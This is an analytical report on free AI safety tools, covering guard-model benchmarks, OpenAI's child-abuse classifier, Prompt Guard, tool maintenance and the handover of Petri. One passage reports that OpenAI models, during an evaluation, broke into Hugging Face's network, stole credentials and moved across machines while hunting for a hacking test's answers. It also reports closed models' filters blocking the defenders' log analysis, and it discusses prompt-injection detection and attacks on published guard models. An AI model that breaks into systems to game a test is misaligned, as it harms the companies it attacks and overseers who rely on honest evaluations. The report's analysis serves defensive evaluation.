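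The classifier is free, but OpenAI keeps it on its own servers and decides who may use it. An organisation has to apply and show that it can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier isn't a public good in the economist's sense, since OpenAI can exclude people. There is a good reason to restrict access, because someone who produces or shares abusive images could use an open copy to find out which ones would escape detection.

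These conditions could have shut out the small companies that need help, because few of them have a system for reviewing and reporting such images. OpenAI partly solved this by connecting the classifier to Coop at launch. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool for both reviewing and reporting, so a small platform can now classify, review and report images without buying software. It still needs people who are trained and willing to look at them.

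OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also announced that the flagged images would be about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from the first estimate. This would help a small team a lot, because its reviewers would have to look at far fewer innocent family photographs.

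Three partners tested the classifier before its release. Their results measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Partner | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal, which runs image and video models for developers | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | How reliable the strongest warnings are | How many abusive images got a weaker warning or none |
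| invideo AI, which makes software for generating videos | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag ended in serious action | Whether the other cases were harmless or just fell short of a ban |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier found 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material | False alarms, and recall for photographs |

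Reviewers did not confirm 28% of fal's flags as new CSAM, but some of those could have been images that investigators already knew about rather than mistakes. Invideo AI's result depends as much on its rules for banning users as on the classifier. All three partners work with AI or moderation professionally, so their results don't show how a small forum with two volunteer moderators would manage.

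OpenAI also published results by age, race and sex. The classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a serious concern about unequal protection. They also praise OpenAI for revealing it, because other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable and may be doing no better. Camille François, a co-author, is the founding president of ROOST, which OpenAI helps to fund. The praise is still fair, because a platform that knows about the gap can lower its threshold or send more images to human reviewers.

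The classifier also had competitors. Google already offered a free service for finding new CSAM, and Coop could connect to it. The nonprofit Thorn sells Safer, software whose classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million files as possible new CSAM, according to Thorn (2026). ROOST writes that such classifiers have often been too expensive and hard to obtain for small organisations. It also writes that thousands of companies registered to report abuse report little or nothing. OpenAI's release gives these organisations another free option and much better documentation, but it will take time to find out how many apply.

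### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models often cite a July 2026 episode in which an open-weight model served a company under attack better than closed ones did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into part of the company's network. The agents uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on a company server, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend.

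Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. To find out what the agents had done, its staff had to review a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the log to leading closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one.

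The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days. No stolen credentials left Hugging Face's network during the analysis. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an evaluation. The models had been looking for the answers to a hacking test.

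The episode is strong evidence for Nvidia's argument that defenders need open models, but it isn't evidence that safety tool releases help them. GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose language model, and it was useful because it processed material the closed services blocked. A guard model with an ordinary rule against hacking instructions might well have blocked the same log. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

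Hugging Face is also better equipped than most companies. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At one byte per parameter, it would need ten of the chips that can each hold the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. Someone asked under Hugging Face's post whether smaller companies could do something similar. Another reader replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, would be enough, but a shop is unlikely to own four of them.

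### What would they have used otherwise?

OpenAI has offered its Moderation API for free for years, so a shop willing to send messages to another company could have had some protection without the open-weight releases. Defenders of those releases therefore go too far when they argue that, without a free guard model, the shop would probably have had none. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a model added that September, which checks images as well as text and is more accurate than its predecessor in languages other than English. In a letter published by Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, OpenAI calls the service "a tool anyone can use". A large developer provides this free service too, but its existence means that the later open-weight releases added less than they seem to have.

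Organisations other than the large developers also make free tools. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. It labels harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, which covers most of what the shop needs from Llama Guard. The institute also published the training data, about 92,000 labelled examples, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss-safeguard. Detoxify, an older and simpler tool that Laura Hanu built at the moderation company Unitary, detects toxic comments but can't apply a policy that the user writes.

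Governments have mostly contributed testing tools. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for running safety tests on language models. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, publishes a similar tool called Project Moonshot. Either could replace some of the developers' free testing software. Neither can screen customers' messages, so the shop would use them before launching its chatbot and would still need a guard model afterwards.

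If Meta had never released Llama Guard, the shop could have used WildGuard instead. But the nonprofits also partly depend on large AI companies. The Allen Institute built WildGuard on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help produce the training data. OpenAI and Google help fund ROOST, and Coop relies on both companies' services to detect abuse. Without the large developers' models and money, some of these alternatives would be worse or wouldn't exist. Releasing a capable language model may therefore have done more for free safety tools than releasing a guard model did.

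The value of an open-weight guard model also depends on how the deployer runs its chatbot. A shoe shop that rents its chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic already gets some screening from the provider and can add the Moderation API for free, so an open-weight guard model gives it little more than a second check. A small clinic that isn't allowed to send patients' messages elsewhere might run an open-weight chatbot on its own computers. It then has no provider to screen the messages and can't use a hosted service, so it needs a guard model it can download. Before December 2023, it would have struggled to find a good one.

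## Do the tools protect those who deploy them?

A free guard model helps the shop only if it catches harmful messages without blocking too many ordinary customers. Researchers can check this by running the model on texts already labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They measure its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless texts it flags.

Independent researchers published several such tests in 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of harmful texts in one test and 89% in another.

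### A test on 79,331 texts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guard models from developers including Alibaba, Google, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They drew 79,331 texts from four public collections and left out topics such as copyright and cybercrime. The remaining unsafe texts covered violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation.

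About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web. Software had scored these sentences for traits such as insult and threat, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if any score was above 0.5. Most of the rest came from BeaverTails, a dataset labelled by people. Only 257 texts came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of explicit harmful requests.

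Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe texts. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of them, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 missed 67%. Harsh and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and recall across the 14 models.

Qwen Guard's lead depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have fallen to 46.75% and its rank from first to tenth.

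### Did gpt-oss-safeguard get a fair test?

OpenAI's model needs a written policy, and OpenAI doesn't supply a default one. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about a rival guard model, therefore had to use a policy written by its own researchers for the comparison. A poor policy can make a good model look bad. According to OpenAI's guide, even a vague word such as "usually" can cause false alarms.

Harsh and colleagues gave the model "NIST category-specific policy prompts", named after the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They did not publish the wording, and they defined the eight categories themselves, so other researchers can't check how good the policies were.

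The labels are probably a bigger problem. Suppose the policy forbids harassment, and a sentence from the web contains swearing about the weather. The scoring software might rate the sentence as highly toxic even though it harasses no one. If gpt-oss-safeguard correctly labelled it safe, Harsh and colleagues would still have counted a miss. Llama Guard 4 had a similar disadvantage, because none of its fourteen categories covers profanity.

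The results for each collection support this explanation. On the web sentences, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 20% of the unsafe texts and Llama Guard 4 caught 22%. On the explicit requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and 93%.

But the scoring software can't be the whole explanation, because on BeaverTails, where people chose the labels, gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 36% of the harmful examples while Qwen Guard caught 95%. Either the policies were poor or the model is weak on this kind of text, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

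### A test on clear-cut messages

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used a much smaller set of requests with cleaner labels. It contained 1,100 harmful requests, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every request, and they left out anything borderline. None of the three works for a company that sells guard models.

In this test, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89.0% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The table compares the two tests. Harsh and colleagues did not report false alarm rates, so the table gives rates calculated from their other results.

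| Guard model | Developer | Recall, Harsh and colleagues | False alarms, Harsh and colleagues | Recall, Waibl and colleagues | False alarms, Waibl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4 billion parameters in the Harsh test, 8 billion in the Waibl test) | Alibaba | 84.0% | 46% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Nvidia | 77.3% | 31% | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 73.8% | 33% | 92.5% | 0.3% |
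| Granite Guardian | IBM | 68.8% | 25% | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | Google | 45.5% | 12% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 33.3% | 11% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | OpenAI | 24.9% | 7% | 89.0% | 0.0% |

Most models did far better on the clear-cut requests. The "safe" texts in the larger test were also unusually hard to classify. About 79% had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cutoff, so a strict guard model would flag many of them.

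A third evaluation, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. It reported F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of a model's flags that are correct). For prompts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87.0%, close to the larger Qwen Guard's 88.4%, while Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5%. The 25% recall in the first test therefore looks like a poor guide to how OpenAI's model handles explicit requests. It may still indicate how well the model would serve a forum that wants to catch insults and veiled threats.

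Google designed ShieldGemma to detect four harms, including hate speech, but it caught 3% of the hate speech in the test by Waibl and colleagues and 65% in the test by Harsh and colleagues. The model's sensitivity to the wording of its policy may explain much of the difference, and a shop could also word its policy badly without noticing.

Overall scores can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular deployer. Llama Guard 4 has a category for suicide and self-harm, but it caught only 64% of the self-harm requests in the clear-cut test, compared with 91% for Qwen Guard and 87% for gpt-oss-safeguard. It did better on chatbots' replies about self-harm, catching 89%. A shop that uses Llama Guard to decide when to show a helpline should check both the customer's message and the chatbot's reply.

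### What the numbers mean for 10,000 messages a day

Suppose a large online shop receives 10,000 messages a day and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. A guard model with 84% recall catches 84 of the harmful messages and misses 16. One with 25% recall catches 25 and misses 75.

On those figures alone, the shop should obviously choose the model with 84% recall. But false alarms change the comparison, and the rate for Qwen Guard follows from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues measured:

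- It caught 83.97% of the 43,393 unsafe texts, or about 36,437.
- Its precision was 68.79%, so it must have flagged 36,437 ÷ 0.6879, or about 52,969 texts.
- About 16,532 of those flags were therefore wrong, which is 46% of the 35,938 safe texts.

At that rate, the shop's guard model would flag 4,554 harmless messages a day and 84 harmful ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. That share was much higher in the test because more than half of the texts there were unsafe, compared with only 1% of the shop's messages.

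| Guard model | Test that supplied the rates | Harmful messages missed, out of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | Harsh and colleagues | 16 | 4,554 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | Harsh and colleagues | 53 | About 680 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Harsh and colleagues | 75 | About 710 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | Waibl and colleagues | 5 | 0, but possibly up to about 130 |
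| gpt-oss-safeguard | Waibl and colleagues | 11 | 0, but possibly up to about 130 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Waibl and colleagues | 30 | About 200 |

The word "possibly" is needed because 300 harmless requests are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to 1.3%. The shop's true figures probably lie between those of the two tests. Most of its customers ask about parcels, which no reasonable guard model should flag, but some harmful messages will be harder to recognise than those in the clear-cut test.

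Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should come first, because a missed threat does more damage than a false alarm. Whether it does depends on how the shop responds to a flag. If a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, thousands of false alarms do little harm. If a flag blocks the customer, that many false alarms will soon lead the shop to switch the guard model off, and it will then catch no threats.

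### Do the free models beat the alternatives?

OpenAI's free Moderation API caught 74.1% of the harmful requests in the clear-cut test and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. In the example, it would miss 26 messages a day. Switching to Qwen Guard would cut that to 5 and switching to gpt-oss-safeguard would cut it to 11, but switching to Llama Guard 4 would raise it to 30.

The best open-weight releases are therefore a real improvement for organizations that can run them. But WildGuard, which a nonprofit published in 2024, also did better than the models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

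A shop may not need a guard model. Waibl and colleagues also gave ordinary language models a short instruction to classify each request as harmful or not. A small model from Mistral caught 92.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of harmful requests. They took two to four times as long as Qwen Guard, but still well under a second. So releasing a good general model may protect smaller deployers nearly as well as releasing a dedicated safety tool.

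### Does publication give users a false sense of security?

David Krueger objected that publishing gpt-oss-safeguard also helps attackers. Nolan adds that attacks developed against open models sometimes also work against closed ones, so publication could weaken the protection of companies that never installed the tool.

Vasilios Mavroudis accepted that sharing a defence might cause some "short-term pain", but argued that it makes the defence stronger in the long run because more experts can find and fix its faults. He thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own main models low, since it had other safeguards and people who continually tested them.

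Mavroudis's argument works only if someone releases the repairs and deployers install them. A deployer that downloads the model once and never updates it gets the short-term harm without the long-term benefit. Robert Trager's defence that the tool is still worth having against less determined attackers is more useful to such a deployer. But it leaves out moderately determined attackers, who would have given up if the model had been secret and may succeed now that it is public. Neither Nolan nor the experts she quotes estimate how many such attackers there are.

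Krueger's warning matters most to deployers who expect deliberate attacks. A distressed customer who tells a chatbot about self-harm isn't trying to get past the guard model, and publishing the model's weights doesn't affect whether it flags the message. The greater danger for the shop is that it will install a tool called a "safeguard", assume the problem is solved and stop reading its chat logs.

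### What happened to prompt injection?

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in December 2023 that Meta's Purple Llama barely covered it. He considered prompt injection far more important than the risks that Meta's new security tests covered. He guessed that Meta had written so little about it because its researchers, like everyone else, didn't know how to fix it.

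Meta later released Prompt Guard, a small model that looks for prompt injections and jailbreaks. The first version came out in July 2024 and the second in April 2025. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has only 86 million parameters, so a shop can run it on an ordinary computer.

Waibl and colleagues tested it on two public collections of prompt injections. It caught 93.5% of the attacks in one and 22.8% in the other, with false alarms on at most 0.3% of harmless texts. The harder collection mixes English with German, and many of its injections contain no obviously harmful request. PIGuard, another detector that anyone can download, caught 85.2% of the attacks in that collection without a false alarm. Meta responded to the gap that Willison identified, but a shop that relies on Prompt Guard alone could still miss most attacks of some kinds.

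### Do the developers promise too much?

The table sets what developers say when they promote their tools beside the limits they state themselves.

| Tool | What the developer says | A limit the developer also states |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Developers can "apply any policy" | Adding more policies at once makes the model slightly less accurate |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | It works especially well in "highly nuanced" areas | A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may be preferable for more complex risks |
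| gpt-oss-safeguard | Both sizes outperform gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model, at applying several policies at once | The smaller one was right 43.6% of the time, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking |
| ShieldGemma | It covers harms "across different models" | It is "highly sensitive" to the wording of a policy |
| Purple Llama, including Llama Guard | The project will "level the playing field" | Gaps in training data may limit Llama Guard 4, for example in some languages |

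Most of this is ordinary product language. OpenAI stated its model's main limits in the announcement, under the heading "Limitations", which a company trying to hide them would not have done. "Level the playing field" is a slogan that few buyers would take literally. Large platforms can still afford specialists, trained classifiers and human reviewers that small companies can't.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives gpt-oss-safeguard's scores in 14 languages, from Arabic to Yoruba. The scores come from general-knowledge questions in a chat, and OpenAI notes that they don't directly measure how well the model applies a policy. The note is clear to a close reader, but a shop with Arabic-speaking customers that misses it might take the scores as evidence that the model can screen their messages.

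A more serious omission concerns conflicting instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the system message, which the model is supposed to obey first. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 51.2% of one set of these tests, compared with 63.9% for the general model it is based on. OpenAI considers the ability less important here because customers aren't meant to chat with a guard model. But in its guide, OpenAI tells users to put the policy in the system message and the customer's text in the user message, which is the arrangement it tested.

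The tests measured whether the model would produce a forbidden phrase, so they don't show how often a customer could change a label. But they suggest a weakness that a deployer should know about, and OpenAI left it out of the announcement.

None of these gaps is strong evidence of safety-washing. OpenAI published almost all the facts that weaken its own claims. Meta's case is more mixed. It left prompt injection almost entirely out of Purple Llama, which made the project look more complete than it was, but it did not claim to have solved the problem.

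OpenAI could still have made its claims much easier to check, as it did a year later by publishing detailed results for its child abuse classifier. Its report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives F1 scores of about 80% to 83% on two public test sets, but no recall or false alarm rate for any particular harm. A shop worried about self-harm can't tell from those scores how many self-harm messages the model will miss.

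## Do developers release their best tools and maintain them?

OpenAI published a comparison of gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach the model copies. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. Safety Reasoner performed better, by an amount that depended on the test, but OpenAI did not release it. OpenAI also published little about which harmful messages gpt-oss-safeguard misses.

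### The tool OpenAI kept

In the test where Safety Reasoner had the largest lead, OpenAI gave each model a text and several policies at once. The model had to label the text under every policy, and its answer counted as correct only if all the labels were right. Under this strict scoring, a model that gets each of five labels right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

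OpenAI also used two public test sets and scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. One test set consists of moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022. The other, ToxicChat, comes from questions people asked an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Several policies at once, all labels right | OpenAI's 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
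| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (ordinary model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (ordinary model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger released model scored 13.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary model OpenAI built it from, and 5.9 points lower than Safety Reasoner. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If there were five, and mistakes were independent, the 5.9-point gap would mean a difference of only about two points per label, roughly 88% for Safety Reasoner against 86% for the released model.

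The gap nearly disappears on the public test sets. The released models scored 0.1 points higher than Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set, a statistically insignificant difference, and 1.4 to 2 points lower on ToxicChat. Safety Reasoner may also have had an advantage in the harder test, because OpenAI trained it to match the judgements of OpenAI's own experts and probably used its own policies in that test.

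A shop with one short policy therefore loses very little by using the released model, but a platform with a dozen policies loses more unless it runs the model separately for each one.

ROOST blurred the difference between the two tools in its announcement. It wrote that the release let everyone study "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products", whereas OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. ROOST's version is a small overstatement of the kind critics call safety-washing, and it came from the nonprofit rather than the company.

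### What OpenAI runs around it

For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers similar to those in its free Moderation API. It tunes them for high recall, which usually means accepting many false alarms. Safety Reasoner then reviews only what they flag, and sorts the chatbot's output into detailed categories that determine how the system responds. It also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step so that OpenAI can block unsafe ones in real time.

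These checks can take a lot of computing. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, but it gave no average.

A small deployer can copy the outline of this system almost for free, with the Moderation API as the first stage and gpt-oss-safeguard as the second. OpenAI suggests that the two can work together. However, the second stage only checks the messages that the first one flags. Since the Moderation API caught fewer harmful requests than gpt-oss-safeguard in the test by Waibl and colleagues, the deployer would be less protected than if it had skipped the API and checked every message with gpt-oss-safeguard. It could set a much lower cutoff for the first stage, but checking everything costs a small deployer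 only a couple of dollars a month, so it doesn't need a first stage.

The shop doesn't get the rest of OpenAI's system, which includes the complete internal policies, the expert judgements used for training, and the staff who watch for new kinds of misuse. The released model also accepts only text.

OpenAI has not explained why it kept Safety Reasoner private. Security is a reasonable guess, since attackers could practise on an exact copy of the model that guards ChatGPT. Safety Reasoner may also be too large for most users to run, or OpenAI may have built it from a model it sells. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay ahead of competitors, but a two-point lead on ToxicChat would have little commercial value. Keeping the better version private is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI released the free one for promotion.

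### Four maintenance records

Developers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but to fix a guard model they usually have to train it further and publish new weights, which users then have to install. A year without changes is therefore a worse sign for a software library than for a guard model, although both eventually need maintenance.

| Tool | What users get | First release | Later record |
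|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia) | Software | April 2023 | 30 releases by 22 May 2026 |
| Purple Llama (Meta) | Open weights and software | December 2023 | New guard models in 2024 and April 2025 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Open weights | July 2024 | Image version in March 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Open weights | October 2025 | Ready-made policies in March 2026 |

**NeMo Guardrails** has the best record. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, lists 30 releases, or about one every five weeks. Many customers had asked Nvidia to make the software less dependent on LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, and version 0.22.0 made LangChain optional. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, the same version fixed a faulty tutorial and let users test their settings without calling a real language model. Some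 users had to rewrite their configuration files to upgrade, so even good maintenance makes work for a small company.

Unless users opt out, the software sends Nvidia anonymous reports of which safety features are active and which providers' language models they have connected, such as OpenAI's. The reports contain no prompts or replies. Nvidia uses them to decide what to work on, and they could also serve as market research. Its packaged service also gives it a commercial reason to maintain the free code.

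**Purple Llama** started well. In *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), Meta promised more tools "in the near future". By early 2025 it had added Llama Guard 2, three versions of Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard, a filter for insecure code and two new editions of its security tests. Ecosyste.ms, another site that tracks software projects, counted 278 changes by 32 contributors and five open issues (bug reports, questions or proposals that nobody has closed). Five is low for a project with nearly 3,000 GitHub followers, though people can close an issue without fixing anything.

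Meta usually released its guard models alongside new Llama models. Llama Guard 2 came with Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 three months later, and Llama Guard 4 in the same month as Llama 4. Meta then moved on to its Muse models and stopped publishing the weights of its most powerful models, but it kept the old guard models available. On the same site as the Muse guides, Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still has the heading "New Updated Model" for a detector from April 2025.

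Meta does not appear to have released a Llama Guard 5 or a guard model made for Muse. About 19 months have passed since Llama Guard 4 came out, compared with nine months between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. A longer gap would be expected if Meta maintained its guard models mainly to support Llama. But Llama Guard 4 can also check text from a Muse model, so Meta may have seen no urgent need for a replacement.

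Google has only partly updated ShieldGemma. The image version uses the newer Gemma 3, but the text version still uses Gemma 2. Nvidia, rather than Google, built a guard model on Gemma 3 that handles both text and images.

OpenAI released **gpt-oss-safeguard** as a "research preview" to collect feedback. On its page for the larger model, OpenAI commits to "jointly iterating on future releases" with ROOST's community. More than a year later, it seems not to have published new weights, and its help page still describes the model as a preview. The teen policies were a useful addition but did not change the model.

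OpenAI also offers no hands-on support to people who run the model themselves. It directs questions to the community on Hugging Face and accepts reports of bugs in its own sample code. Neither is enough to fix the model's weakness with conflicting instructions. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that "more research is needed to understand why" the released models tend to do worse on this than the ordinary ones. Anyone running the original weights still has this weakness, whatever OpenAI has learned since.

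### Two older free tools

Most of these tools are too new to show whether a company will support free safety technology for a decade. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Google's Perspective API are old enough, and they have had very different outcomes.

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. It recognises known child abuse images by matching their hashes, which stay nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. Microsoft donated the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and in 2015 it added a free hosted version for companies that didn't want to run the software themselves.

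PhotoDNA has probably lasted partly because Microsoft needs it for its own services. NCMEC and similar organisations also share the upkeep by adding fingerprints to the list, which keeps it current even if Microsoft barely changes the matching method. Microsoft could also expect terrible publicity if it abandoned a tool against child abuse.

But Microsoft decides who may use PhotoDNA, much as OpenAI does with its child abuse classifier. ROOST complains that hash matching in general has long had scarce documentation and opaque procedures for getting access. Good maintenance also can't make PhotoDNA detect newly made images, which generative AI has made much easier to produce.

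Perspective API is closing after almost ten years. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, launched it in 2017. Websites sent it comments, and it scored how likely readers were to find each one toxic. The New York Times used it to open more articles to comments, and by 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective API's last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool and a change in its own mission. It will not help users move to another tool, but it notes that others have built tools inspired by Perspective. Users had nearly a year's notice. On 8 January, qixils (2026), in *Add Perspective API*, proposed adding the service to a public list of discontinued Google products and included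 a message from Jigsaw that mentioned "thousands of partners".

Jigsaw's explanation is plausible, since ordinary language models can now do much of the same work, but switching still takes work for users. The forum software company Discourse had an official Perspective plugin that could warn people before they posted something toxic or send the post to a moderator. Discourse staff advised forum owners to migrate. A volunteer who runs a small forum has to choose a replacement, then set and test new cutoffs, because a score of 0.8 may mean something quite different in another tool.

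Researchers will also lose a way to measure toxicity. Perspective supplied the toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts, the source of most of the texts in the guard model test by Harsh and colleagues. After December, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective for comparison. Even before the shutdown, Google could change the scores by retraining the model. Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues found in 2023 that rescoring old results with the then-current version changed how some language models ranked.

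Some of Jigsaw's work will remain usable after Perspective closes. Jigsaw published large collections of labelled comments, which Laura Hanu used to train Detoxify, the free toxicity detector. Anyone who has Detoxify can keep running it.

Nearly ten years of free service is a substantial gift, and Jigsaw gave much more notice than many start-ups do when they fail. But the closure shows that anyone who relies on OpenAI's Moderation API, as the messaging platform Kyodo does, could lose it too.

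### Handing a tool to someone else

A developer that no longer wants to maintain a tool, or wants others to trust the tool more, can give it to an independent organisation. Anthropic did this with Petri, a free set of tests it launched in October 2025. Petri checks whether a language model deceives people, flatters them or cooperates with harmful requests. An AI "auditor" simulates a situation and talks to the model, and an AI "judge" scores the conversation.

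Anthropic gave away Petri, a tool it has itself used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI (Mitchell, 8 May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

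Anthropic said it did this so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral and credible. This also serves Anthropic, because a good score for Claude is more convincing if Anthropic doesn't control the test. But it benefits everyone else who uses Petri too.

The transfer came with a major new version, Petri 3.0. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use, so the model is less likely to notice it is being tested. Early updates to Petri 3.0 also fixed problems with testing Claude's competitors, which Petri has to test properly to be of much use as a neutral standard. For example, Meridian Labs changed how Petri describes its tools because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok had rejected the old format.

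Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for Petri's upkeep. The source of funding will partly determine how independent Meridian Labs is and what happens to Petri if Anthropic loses interest.

ROOST supports gpt-oss-safeguard but has not taken it over in the same way, and OpenAI still decides whether to train a new version. Before the release, ROOST spent months helping OpenAI find out what developers needed, testing the model and writing the user guide. It now runs the ROOST Model Community, where users can share test results, attend a meeting every two weeks and pass complaints to the models' developers.

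Petri was easier to hand over than a guard model would be, because it is mostly ordinary software. A few good programmers can maintain it, although running it requires access to capable language models. ROOST notes that developing AI models takes sensitive training data and a lot of computing power. OpenAI published neither the training data nor Safety Reasoner, so a nonprofit that wanted to improve gpt-oss-safeguard would have to collect its own examples and pay for the training.

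### Can a permanent tool go out of date?

ROOST says gpt-oss-safeguard can "never be withdrawn". That is true in the sense that matters most after the closure of Perspective, because the shop's copy would still work even if OpenAI deleted its download page.

But harmful messages will change while the weights stay the same. Suppose gpt-oss-safeguard catches 89 of the 100 harmful messages that a large shop receives each day. A year later, a fifth of the harmful messages take new forms, and the model catches only 40% of those. It now catches about 79 a day, 71 of the old kind and 8 of the new. The shop sees only a drop in flags, which looks like better behavior by its customers.

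Jigsaw at least told its users when Perspective would stop. Nobody tells the shop that its guard model has become less effective.

A guard model that reads the user's policy should go out of date more slowly than one with fixed categories. If teenagers invent a new name for a dangerous challenge, the user can add the name to the policy that afternoon. But a better policy does little against a message that tricks the model into ignoring it, and it can't make a text-only model read images. Somebody has to train a new model to fix those problems.

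The shop can at least find out when it needs one. Each month it can add recent examples to the labelled messages it used to choose the guard model, then run the model on them again to see whether recall has fallen. The examples it most needs are messages the model failed to flag, so someone has to keep reading a sample of ordinary conversations to find them.

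## What evidence would tell the two readings apart?

Much of the evidence about free safety tools fits both readings. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a permissive licence, which seems to support the public-good reading, but a company that only wanted publicity for its models might well choose the same licence because more people would then try the tool.

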